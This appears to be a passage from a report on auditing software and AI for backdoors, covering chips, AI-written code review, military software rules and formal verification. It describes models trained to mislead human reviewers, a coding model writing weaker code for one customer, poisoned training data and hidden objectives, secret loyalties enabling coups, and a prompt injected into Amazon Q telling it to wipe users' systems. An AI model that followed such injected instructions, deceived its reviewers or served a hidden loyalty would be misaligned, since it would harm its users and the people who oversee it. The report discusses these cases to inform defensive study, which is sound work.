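The H20 is a less advanced AI processor that Nvidia sells in China. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the United States reversed an effective ban on these sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator also asked for supporting evidence.

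Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's reasons for the summons. In its notice, the regulator cited reports of serious security problems in Nvidia's chips, without identifying any. It also said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

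These are understandable reasons for a foreign buyer to ask questions, but they are not evidence that the H20 has a hidden function. Lawmakers who want to require a feature in future chips have not shown that current chips already have it.

Nvidia denied the allegation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, saying that its chips have none of these and should not have them. The company argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who discovered it could use it. It cites as an example the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

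That is a good argument against putting kill switches in chips, but it cannot prove that a particular chip has none. Both sides also had other interests. Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China and to discourage American lawmakers from requiring such controls. By 12 August, Beijing was urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). That could reflect a security concern, a wish to help Chinese chipmakers, or both.

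The comparison that Puschner and colleagues used successfully could show that the foundry had built what Nvidia designed, but it would not settle this dispute, because the regulator suspected the design itself. To rule out a hidden function, Chinese inspectors would have to read the design, which Nvidia has good reason to withhold from a country that is trying to build competing chips. Proving that a hidden function exists would be much easier. Chinese engineers could buy H20s, test them as Skorobogatov and Woods tested the Actel chip, and publish a demonstration that others could repeat, which the regulator's notice did not include.

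## Does AI-written code become hard to read when nobody is hiding anything?

Code can be very hard to read even if everyone involved is honest. Training may reward a model for code that works, whether or not anyone can follow it. A model may also write in a style that human programmers do not use, or write more than people have time to read.

Published measurements suggest that AI-written code is more repetitive than human-written code, but results on complexity are mixed. The amount of code is probably a bigger problem for reviewers than its style.

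### When only the answer counts

The best-known experiment on this question used school mathematics, not code. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained GPT-4-family models to solve word problems. They first rewarded a model only for getting the right final answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

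OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The model's training had rewarded neither obscurity nor clarity.

To restore some clarity, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two steps:

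1. They trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned one for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly.

The sneaky solutions then went into the verifier's training data for the next round, so old tricks stopped working. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end they could check them as well as they could check the original model's.

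The helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when training rewarded correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training on correct answers alone.

The verifier also had to be the right size. The method worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Poorly chosen settings may explain some of this, but the last result suggests that writing for a strong AI checker does not necessarily make a model's work clear to people.

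The experiment used one set of easy problems with known answers and a 45-second check, which is very different from an audit. Kirchner and colleagues left code to future work.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the original method. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

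Applying this to code would be harder because a program has no single final answer. The rewritten solution had the same final answer as the original 99.8% of the time, but a readable rewrite of a program would have to behave like the original on every input, including any rare one that triggers a backdoor.

### The same problem in code

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) watched people check short programs and found that reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate such a reviewer, they rewarded a small coding model based only on whether its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

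Ten students then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They were wrong about 31.3% of the programs written before this training and 45.7% of those written after it. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, although the model had not become better at programming.

The incorrect programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Students who could not follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

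When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often. This seems to contradict Kirchner and colleagues, whose solutions became unreadable under the same kind of reward. The difference may be that a grader of word problems checks only the final answer, so the text before it can be nonsense, whereas a program's text has to run.

Both experiments show that training can make a model's work harder to check without anyone intending it. They are too old to show how readable current models' code is.

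### What the measurements show

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 AI agents write programs and then repeatedly extend them as the requirements changed. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and the researchers measured two kinds of poor quality at each stage.

Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that is in overly complicated functions, meaning those with more than ten independent paths through them. Each function's complexity is its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its length.

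The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Both measures got worse in about three-quarters of the runs as the agents added features.

The verbosity comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the researchers based their list of wasteful patterns partly on what agents tend to write. A list based on people's bad habits might have given a different result. The erosion measure does not have this problem.

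Newer models were not always better. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. Telling agents to write clean code reduced initial verbosity by up to about a third, but the code then deteriorated as quickly as it did without those instructions. The instructions also raised the cost of each stage by an average of 12.1% and slightly reduced the share of correct programs.

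Code that AI agents contribute to real projects is similarly repetitive. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compares pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program) from AI agents and from people. The agents' average redundancy score was 0.29, compared with 0.15 for people, but traditional measures of complexity barely differed. A reviewer looking at a single AI-written function might therefore find it as simple as a human-written one. But someone who later fixes a fault in one copy of repeated code may miss the others.

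Some results are more favourable to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues in which developers had to build on code that other people had written with AI help. The experiment found no sign that this code was harder to maintain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code.

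But Kadam also cites a study of GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Development sped up only temporarily, while the code's complexity and the number of warnings from automatic code checkers rose and stayed high. People working with AI may well write clear code in an experiment and still let a project get messier over the years.

Making AI-written code clearer is difficult. In Kadam's tests, asking for better quality increased the number of maintainability problems in every model's code. When a model revised its code to reduce warnings from an automatic checker, the warnings decreased, but an AI judge rated the revised code lower. An owner who sets a target score for readability may therefore get a better score without more readable code.

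*Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) reports that when agents tried to make code more readable, they often made it longer and lowered its score on a standard maintainability measure. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who had used an agent to write a small game understood the program better when it had fewer lines and comments. People who understood their program may have kept it short, so this correlation doesn't show that brevity helped them, but it is a reason to doubt that longer explanations will help a reviewer.

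### Twice as much code to review

He et al. studied code review at a business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, and by the end about 90% were labeled as AI-written. The company did not assign AI tools at random, so the researchers cannot be sure how much of the increase AI caused. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 1.5 times.

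Reviewers could not keep up because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Even so, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. It is much weaker evidence about auditability, because developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem. The figure would not capture working code that nobody understands or a backdoor that has not yet been triggered. The researchers also warn that reversals miss many defects and maintenance problems.

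The evidence from public AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code. But the review rate dropped below 30% among the heavily automated contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators".

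The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which students spent about nine minutes on each program, allows a rough estimate of how much work full human review would take. Suppose a team of 100 developers produces pull requests at the rates He and colleagues measured, and one person spends nine minutes checking each.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026, same time per request | April 2026, time in proportion to length |
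|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month | 2,120 | 4,430 | 4,430 |
| Minutes for each | 9 | 9 | 15.7 |
| Review hours a month | 318 | 665 | 1,158 |

Doubling the number of changes doubles the work, and longer changes bring the total to 3.6 times the original. That is still only about 12 hours a month per developer, which most companies could spare.

But nine minutes was not enough even for the short programs in that experiment, where the students were wrong about a third to nearly half of the time. If a safety-critical change took five times as long to check, checking would rise from 16 hours a month per developer to 58, more than a third of a full-time job. A company would then have to hire many more reviewers, slow down, or rely on AI reviewers, which still miss many planted flaws.

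### Doing without source code

Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has proposed a much bigger change, in which AI would skip source code and write binaries directly. Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026) traces the remarks to a company-wide meeting at xAI. Musk thought this might happen by the end of 2026. In a clip quoted by 24/7 Wall St. (2026), he called traditional coding "an intermediate step" that would no longer be needed.

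The main argument for having AI write binaries directly is speed. In NDTV's *Elon Musk predicts coding will be obsolete*, Musk claims that AI can create a much more efficient binary than any compiler can. The blogger es617 points out that programmers already trust compilers to write machine instructions that almost nobody reads, which makes the idea less strange than it sounds.

However, a compiler gives the same output for the same input, whereas a language model may not. Engineers can also test a compiler thoroughly or prove properties of it. Musk's proposal would therefore replace one of the most dependable steps in making software with a less dependable one. Compilers already translate code into binaries in milliseconds, as engrlog argues in *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*.

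The promised speed is also uncertain. Kadam found that more capable models did not write more efficient code, but those tests covered source code, and a model might do better writing machine instructions.

Source code may also be useful to AI itself. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), agents completed as many of 33 tasks in messy code as in clean code, but clean code reduced their "footprint" while they worked. An engineer quoted in Machine Design's *Will AI Replace Programmers?* expects programming languages to become obsolete eventually but says people will still need to understand, check and fix software.

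es617 writes that direct binaries would leave "nothing to audit". That goes too far, since Dragon Sector read the Polish trains' software without its source, and models such as Astra can now read many binaries. But reviewers would lose the names and comments that explain what a program is for, as well as the automatic checks that work on source code. They would also find it harder to review one change at a time. Today they can usually read just the altered lines, but a model that generates a new binary may change the whole program.

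The owner also couldn't demand a readable version from the supplier, because none would exist. A dispute like the one over the Polish trains would then always require reverse engineering, even if the manufacturer cooperated fully.

A model could write a readable version to go with each binary, but an auditor would have to confirm that the two match, as with obfuscated code. If the readable version is complete, the owner can avoid this problem by compiling and running it instead, losing only whatever extra speed the model's binary offered.

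## How do armed forces protect their software and still inspect it?

Armed forces want an enemy who captures a weapon to find its software unreadable, but their own inspectors need to be able to read it. The US Department of Defense has policies for both, and its under secretary for research and engineering has a leading role in each. (The Trump administration prefers the name Department of War, which the newest rules use.)

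The policies are compatible if the department inspects readable source and then protects only the binary it ships. To do this, the department needs the source and control over the process that turns it into a binary. With commercial software, it often has neither. An ally that buys an American weapon is usually in the same position.

### Protecting a weapon that other people will hold

Anti-tamper is the military term for measures that delay or prevent the extraction of technology from a captured or exported weapon. The Department of Defense's policy, Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), applies to "critical program information", roughly the technology that gives American forces their advantage. Someone who reverse engineers this technology could copy it, alter the weapon or develop countermeasures.

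The directive requires programmes to consider how much damage a loss would cause and how exposed the system will be when deciding how much protection it needs. A missile that may land unexploded in enemy territory therefore needs more protection than a computer that never leaves an American base.

Much of the policy concerns exports, including sales between governments, direct sales by companies, gifts of surplus equipment and joint development programmes. The secretary of the Air Force, who manages anti-tamper for the whole department, must confirm that a system meets the requirements before it goes abroad. The department presents this as a way to make sales possible, since it could not safely sell some weapons without protection.

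Each service must also have people from outside a programme evaluate that programme's anti-tamper measures. These evaluators check whether the protection works, which does not show whether the protected software is harmless.

AI may shorten the delay that anti-tamper protection provides. Many weapons stay in service for decades, so engineers may have designed their protection with only human analysts in mind. Protecting the binaries barely lowered Astra's score on SRE-Bench, which is a reason to reassess older designs. This result does not show that Astra could extract the software from a captured missile, because the benchmark gave every agent the binary to start with, and military protection can also involve hardware.

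### What the department has to know about its own software

Section 933 of the defence authorisation act for 2013 defines the opposite requirement, software assurance, as the level of confidence that software works as intended and is free of vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or accidental. The section's other provisions, in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program* (2013), required the department to use automated tools to look for vulnerabilities throughout a system's life, from development to retirement. The department also had to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, write the fixes into contracts and consider them when choosing suppliers.

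The current rules use a slightly weaker definition. Instruction 5200.44, the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), defines software assurance as confidence that software is free of *known* vulnerabilities. This is more realistic, since nobody can show that a large program has no unknown vulnerabilities. But software with a well-hidden backdoor could meet the definition, because the backdoor is unknown. The instruction's definition of assurance for whole systems is better on this point because it requires them to function "as intended, and only as intended".

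The instruction applies to weapons and other important systems. In a criticality analysis, engineers break each system down into functions, identify the ones its mission depends on, and trace them to particular hardware and software. The Defense Intelligence Agency can then investigate the suppliers of those parts. Custom chips normally have to come from accredited suppliers, which should reduce the risk of hardware trojans.

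This analysis can make inspection much more manageable. If it cut the 10,000 components in the earlier example to 500, the AI reviewer would raise about 110 false alarms instead of about 2,200.

Engineers might wrongly leave out a component that looks unimportant, such as XZ Utils. To address this, the instruction also treats a component as critical if the system's design could let it introduce a vulnerability into a critical function. But engineers have to know about all the connections to apply that rule, and almost nobody had thought about the one between XZ Utils and SSH.

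Few programme offices have their own experts in finding backdoors. In December 2013, Congress told the department to set up a federation to help them, now called the Joint Federated Assurance Center. It shares the expertise and tools of organisations across the department, and its duties include managing licences for software that detects vulnerabilities. It also sponsors research to improve such tools, working with the National Security Agency on software and the Defense Microelectronics Activity on hardware. Programmes have to use its services only "as appropriate", so a specialist may not have examined a particular weapon.

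### Faster approval

Software usually needs a formal approval, called an Authority to Operate, before it can run on a military network, and getting one can take months. On 24 April 2025, Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, signed a memo to speed up the process. The Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* announced a 90-day sprint to plan new security requirements, ways to verify software, and secure methods for sharing information about it. The government would still decide which risks to accept.

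The department asked industry for ideas about tools, outside assessors, automation and AI. It received more than 500 responses and promised to draft a framework by the end of July, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans to Release Final SWFT Framework in July*. *SWFT Industry Feedback Highlight Challenges, Opportunities in Pentagon’s Software Security Initiative* (Collins, 2025) reported that Arrington had published a summary of the responses by mid-December. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* describes the initiative as changing from a 90-day sprint into a permanent, automated system for the whole department.

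The Army has gone further with Project Gatekeeper, which it planned to start on 23 October 2026. Companies will be able to submit code for an AI to check in an isolated environment, even before they have a contract (Lawrence, 2026, *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*). Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants companies to get "the green check mark" within minutes.

Officials say they are not lowering the security requirements. Chiulli reasonably argues that the Army is better off with a monitored entry point for code than not knowing how code reaches it. The Army sees code early, and honest companies can quickly correct their mistakes.

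A green check mark from an AI is still weak evidence that code has no backdoor, as were the clean reports in the example of 10,000 components. A newer model reading source code should do better, but Lawrence reports no detection or false-alarm rates for Gatekeeper. Until the Army has measured these rates by planting flaws in code, it would be sensible to use the scan as a first filter and have specialists examine anything safety-critical.

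### Inspect first, protect afterwards

For a weapon whose source the department has, the usual way to satisfy both policies is roughly this:

1. Engineers identify the functions the mission depends on and the technology an enemy would want. Both go into the Program Protection Plan, which has the anti-tamper plan as an appendix.
2. Reviewers examine the readable source, using automated tools, simulated attacks and their own reading.
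3. An automated process builds the binary from the reviewed source and records what went into it.
4. Engineers add the anti-tamper protection to the version that will be shipped.
5. Testers check that the protected weapon still works, and independent evaluators check the protection.
6. The department keeps the source, the build records and any keys, so that it can investigate a later fault without having to break its own protection.

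The third step matters because reviewing the source does little good if the binary contains something else, as it did with XZ Utils. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, requires an automated build that protects software from tampering and produces a verifiable history of where the software came from and how it was made.

Such a history can show that a binary came from a particular version of the source, but not that the source is harmless. If reviewers missed a backdoor in the second step, the controlled build will include it.

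The fourth step is probably the weakest. Adding protection changes the program after the review and deliberately makes the result hard to compare with what the reviewers saw. A dishonest engineer or a compromised protection tool could add a hidden function at this point. Running the same tests on the protected and unprotected versions would catch many accidental changes but could easily miss a hidden function with a rare trigger.

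The department can reduce this risk by making protection part of the controlled build, so that no one applies it by hand and every change leaves a record. It should also examine the protection tool as carefully as the weapon's own software. In this arrangement, an inspector who suspects tampering can rebuild the protected binary from the stored source and compare the two. (This works only if the build is reproducible.)

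Each update should go through the whole sequence again, but a service at war may not want to wait. A department that rushes these later reviews will not know what software its weapons are running, even if it reviewed the first version thoroughly.

### When the government does not have the source

The sequence fails at the second step if the department cannot get readable source code. Under American procurement rules, what the government may do with software depends largely on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all of the development, it normally gets unlimited rights to use, change and share the code. If a company shared the cost, the government usually gets government purpose rights, which let it share the code with other contractors for government work but not for commercial use. It has much narrower rights to software that a company developed entirely with its own money.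 For commercial products, it generally accepts the seller's ordinary licence.

The Department of War now tells its organisations to seek unlimited rights by default, with government purpose rights as the second choice. In the same instruction, however, it tells them to use existing commercial products before developing new software. This saves time and money, but many of those products come only as binaries. For these, the department has to rely on a list of components, the supplier's evidence about its security practices, and its own tests.

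A legal right to source code is also of little use without a copy of the code. The contract has to require delivery of the source and the build instructions, and someone has to check that they produce the binary in use. As the Polish rail operator Koleje Dolnośląskie learned with its trains, asking for this before signing is much cheaper than asking afterwards, when only one company can maintain the system.

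If a supplier refuses to hand over its source code, source escrow is a possible compromise. It would let the department read the code after an unexplained failure or if the supplier went out of business. It is less useful for finding a backdoor before it causes a failure, unless the agreement also allows an initial inspection.

### Allies who cannot read what they fly

The American government may have trouble getting source code from its suppliers, but an allied government that buys American weapons is in a weaker position. The best-known example is the F-35, a fighter jet made by Lockheed Martin.

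Britain helped pay for the F-35's development. In 2006 its procurement minister, Paul Drayson, threatened to pull out unless Britain got the technology it needed to operate and upgrade the aircraft independently. Britain received assurances and stayed. But in November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who headed the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would not give the source code to any other country. Instead, it planned to update its partners' software at a centre in Florida.

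The anti-tamper policy helps explain this refusal. Every additional copy of the source code gives spies another chance to steal it, and the protection on exported aircraft would be of little use if the readable version leaked. Withholding the source also keeps buyers dependent on the United States, which they may not like.

The issue returned in March 2025, after the United States temporarily stopped sending military aid to Ukraine and sharing intelligence with it. Europeans began to ask whether Washington could remotely disable aircraft it had sold. Joachim Schranzhofer, a spokesperson for the German defence company Hensoldt, told the newspaper *Bild* that a "kill switch" was more than a rumour.

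The Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office replied that there is no kill switch. Switzerland's defence ministry and Belgium's chief of defence also denied that the United States could control the jets remotely.

Nobody has published evidence of a kill switch, but the official replies are no substitute for an audit. Buyers cannot rule out a hidden function by testing their own aircraft, and China had the same problem with Nvidia's H20.

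The United States would also have little need for a kill switch. The F-35 needs spare parts, software updates and mission data, the files that help it recognise threats such as enemy radars. Much of this comes through the United States, which could weaken an ally's fleet by withholding it. Schranzhofer made a similar point about the American system for planning missions.

An ally with access to the source code could look for hidden functions, but to become independent it would also have to build, test and install its own version and find another supplier of parts. Israel has gone further than other buyers by negotiating the right to add its own systems to its F-35s, though it still depends on American support.

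A more modest arrangement would let an ally's inspectors read the most critical code at an American site without taking a copy. The inspectors would also need a way to confirm that the binaries in their country's aircraft came from that code. This might satisfy an ally worried about a kill switch, but not one worried about the supply of spare parts.

### Who wrote the code?

The department increasingly has to ask how code was written as well as what it does. In *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?*, Markus Sandelin (2026) argues that armed forces already use a great deal of AI-written code and cannot tell which code it is. Sandelin works on AI at NATO's communications agency but wrote the article in a personal capacity for War on the Rocks, a national security website.

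Sandelin traces where the software in a hypothetical command-and-control system comes from. The supplier's programmers use AI assistants. Their program relies on open-source components, which rely on hundreds of others, and the volunteers who maintain these components also use AI assistants. The program runs on an operating system and firmware, some of it from companies that reveal little about how they work. Nobody records which of this code came from an AI.

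Finished code has no mark that shows whether a person or an AI wrote it. Sandelin therefore thinks a ban on AI-written code would be unenforceable and possibly harmful. Programmers would secretly keep using AI tools because they work faster with them, and the ministry would be unable to monitor that use.

The figures in the article are only indirect evidence about weapons. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of its repositories. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, says its assistant writes 46% of the code in files where it is switched on. Neither figure covers all of a company's code, and both come from a business that sells AI coding tools. Sandelin's main claim is still very plausible, because weapons use a lot of commercial and open-source software.

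AI-written code is a bigger concern if someone can tamper with the tools that write it. Sandelin cites an experiment in which altering 160 of 80,000 training files gave a coding model a backdoor. He suggests that altering the same number could compromise a model that writes code for millions of people, but the experiment does not show this, because commercial models train on far more code.

An incident in July 2025 is more worrying because it involved a real product. An attacker inserted a malicious instruction into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with more than 964,000 installations. The instruction told the AI to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources. This version was available for two days, and according to Sandelin, only an error in the attacker's code prevented damage.

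Many coding tools also rely on the same three or four models, so one compromised model could put similar flaws into many unrelated weapons. Sandelin sensibly recommends having a different model review the code, though models trained on much of the same data may miss some of the same flaws.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI coding

The department has chosen to encourage AI coding and regulate it. In March 2026, its AI office and the Army asked companies for AI coding tools that its software developers could use, as CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Enterprise-Scale AI Coding Tools Across Defense Department* (2026) reports. The September instruction then set rules for using them:

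- A person must review and approve AI-written changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions.
- All AI-written code must go through the same or similar reviews and tests as other code.
- Projects must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.
- Developers may not enter non-public code into AI tools that the department has not approved.
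- Suppliers of approved tools must promise not to use government data to train public models, and the department must be able to audit how people use the tools.

The developers remain fully accountable for the code. In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) takes this to mean that staff could be held responsible if something goes wrong.

The record of models is the most useful new requirement. If a model turned out to write weaker code for certain customers, as Qwen3-Coder did for a US defence contractor, the department could find the projects that had used it without searching every program it owns.

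The record has gaps, however. It covers whole projects and does not have to show which lines a model wrote. It relies on contractors to fill it in honestly, and they may not know which models volunteers used to write their open-source components. The instruction also exempts most research and prototypes until they enter acquisition or operational use. By then it may be too late to trace the code, because, as Sandelin points out, someone has to record where code came from when a tool generates it.

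Human approval is a good minimum, but its value depends on whether the reviewer understands the code. The instruction requires an explicit check for security vulnerabilities, and an experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests that asking reviewers to look for vulnerabilities greatly improves detection. The instruction's general principles favour "simplicity and testability", but its section on AI sets no standard for readability. A reviewer could reject code that is too hard to follow, but the AI rules don't require this.

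The approval rule also depends on developers disclosing that they used AI, since a reviewer cannot tell from the code. It would be simpler to require human review of every change to a safety-critical function, whether or not AI wrote it.

### Military AI with a secret loyalty

AI may also run weapons, and inspecting a trained model is much harder than inspecting source code. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that military AI could have secret loyalties, meaning that it would appear to serve the state while advancing the interests of one person or a small group.

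Their argument starts from the fact that people who want to seize power illegally have always needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems loyal to the plotters did these jobs, this protection would disappear. The plotters might not need to control most of the armed forces, because small groups of soldiers have carried out successful coups when the rest did not intervene.

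A senior person at an AI company could create such a loyalty, and so could a foreign government that gained access to the training process. As AI does more of the work of building new models, a disloyal model could also pass its loyalty on to its successors, including some that the armed forces buy later.

A secret loyalty in an AI model would be harder to find than the locking code in the Polish trains, which had fixed conditions that an analyst could read. A sufficiently capable model might need no fixed trigger, because it could judge for itself when to act, and it could behave well during tests.

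Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to audit their models for secret loyalties. Auditors would test how a model behaves when it seems to have an opportunity to act on one, examine its internal workings, and check its training data. The companies would also need strong security to stop anyone from secretly changing a model. The three also recommend that armed forces use AI from several suppliers, so that one disloyal model could not control everything. Some researchers now use the term AI integrity for the broader aim of keeping backdoors and secret loyalties out of models.

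Some evidence suggests that such audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only submit prompts, did not. This suggests that an armed force should not accept a model it can only query. The test was easier than a real audit, though, because the teams had reason to think something was wrong and nobody had designed the objective to survive a determined search.

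The most obvious objection is that secret loyalties of this kind are still hypothetical. Hubinger and colleagues showed that a simple hidden rule can survive safety training. A lasting loyalty to a particular person, which the model pursues intelligently in unfamiliar situations, would be much more complicated. Installing one might also require help from several people, any of whom could report it.

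Another objection is that AI could help someone carry out a coup only if armed forces first gave it a great deal of independent power, which commanders may be too cautious to do. That caution is reassuring for now, but a war or an arms race could weaken it, and by then it would be late to start developing audits.

Using several suppliers, as recommended, limits what one disloyal model can do, but it also gives an attacker more companies to infiltrate. It helps only if every model needs approval from another system or a person before taking a dangerous action.

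Audits create a security risk because auditors need the weights and training data, which armed forces want as few people as possible to have. The department already handles a similar problem in anti-tamper by relying on evaluators who are independent of the programme but follow the department's security rules. It could do the same for military AI, although evaluators who answer to the same leaders would be a weak safeguard if those leaders were planning a coup.

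## Can proofs and reproducible builds replace reading?

An ordinary inspection depends on a person or an AI understanding the code. Formal verification is another way to establish what a program does. Someone writes a specification of what the program must and must not do, and supplies a mathematical proof that the program meets it. A computer then checks the proof.

Such proofs have worked very well for small, critical pieces of software, and AI is making them much less work to produce. But someone still has to read the specification and judge whether it is right. The owner also has to know that the binary in use was built from the program the proof covers, and reproducible builds can help with that.

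### Opening a bank account

Suppose a bank's program has a function that opens accounts. It takes an account number and the ledger, which lists all the accounts and their balances, and produces an updated ledger. Its specification has two lines:

1. If the account does not exist yet, its balance after opening is zero.
2. The balance of every other account stays the same.

(The first line comes from an example in *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI can write verified programs.)

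The function adds an entry to the top of the ledger, with the new account number and a balance of zero. To look up a balance, the program reads down from the top and stops at the first entry with the right number. A search for the new account stops at the new entry and finds zero, which proves the first line. A search for any other account passes the new entry and continues through the old ledger, so it finds the same balance as before, which proves the second line.

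The proof covers every possible account number and ledger, including combinations nobody would think to test. A person or an AI writes it in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step.

The proof is valid, but the function has a serious flaw. If a clerk opens an account that already exists, the new entry hides the old one and the customer's balance drops to zero. The specification allows this because its first line covers only accounts that do not exist yet and its second covers only accounts other than the one being opened. It also sets no limits on who may use the function or how long it may take.

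An auditor with this proof doesn't need to read the function, however complicated it is, but still has to work out what the two lines leave out. That is easy here but much harder for a large program. The 43 programs in Vero have 2,705 specifications, an average of 63 each.

### Why a proof could make opaque code acceptable

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people could safely use an AI's work without understanding or trusting the AI. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a cheap, reliable machine can check one routinely. No AI, however intelligent, can prove something false. An owner could therefore demand a proof with every program and refuse to run any whose proof fails the check. George Necula proposed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in a 1998 thesis.

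For an auditor, checking a proof would be much better than reading the code, because it would work even if the code was obfuscated or someone had tampered with the model that wrote it. Quarkslab's agents wrote confident accounts of work they had never done, but an invented proof would fail the check.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They would leave most of this to AI but keep people in charge of the specification, with AI helping them make it complete. They expect the finished programs to be ordinary code into which AI has translated what it learned, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify easily.

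*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) applies a similar idea to AI systems that act in the world. It proposes a safety guarantee with three parts: a world model (a description of how the system's surroundings behave), a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and err on the side of caution, but it need not describe everything.

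A world model hardly matters for the bank's function, but a world model for a train's automatic brakes would have to include the train's weight and the grip of wet rails.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the minimal core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while ordinary operating systems have tens of millions.

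The Trustworthy Systems group, which developed the seL4 kernel, completed the first proof of it in 2009. According to the group's *Proof Statistics*, the kernel then had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long and, if printed, would have made a stack of paper about half a metre high.

The whole project took about 25 person-years. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the first proof at 11 person-years, not counting tools that other projects could reuse. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

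The main proof shows that the C code does what its specification describes. Later proofs show that the specification has security properties, such as keeping one program from reading or changing another's data without permission.

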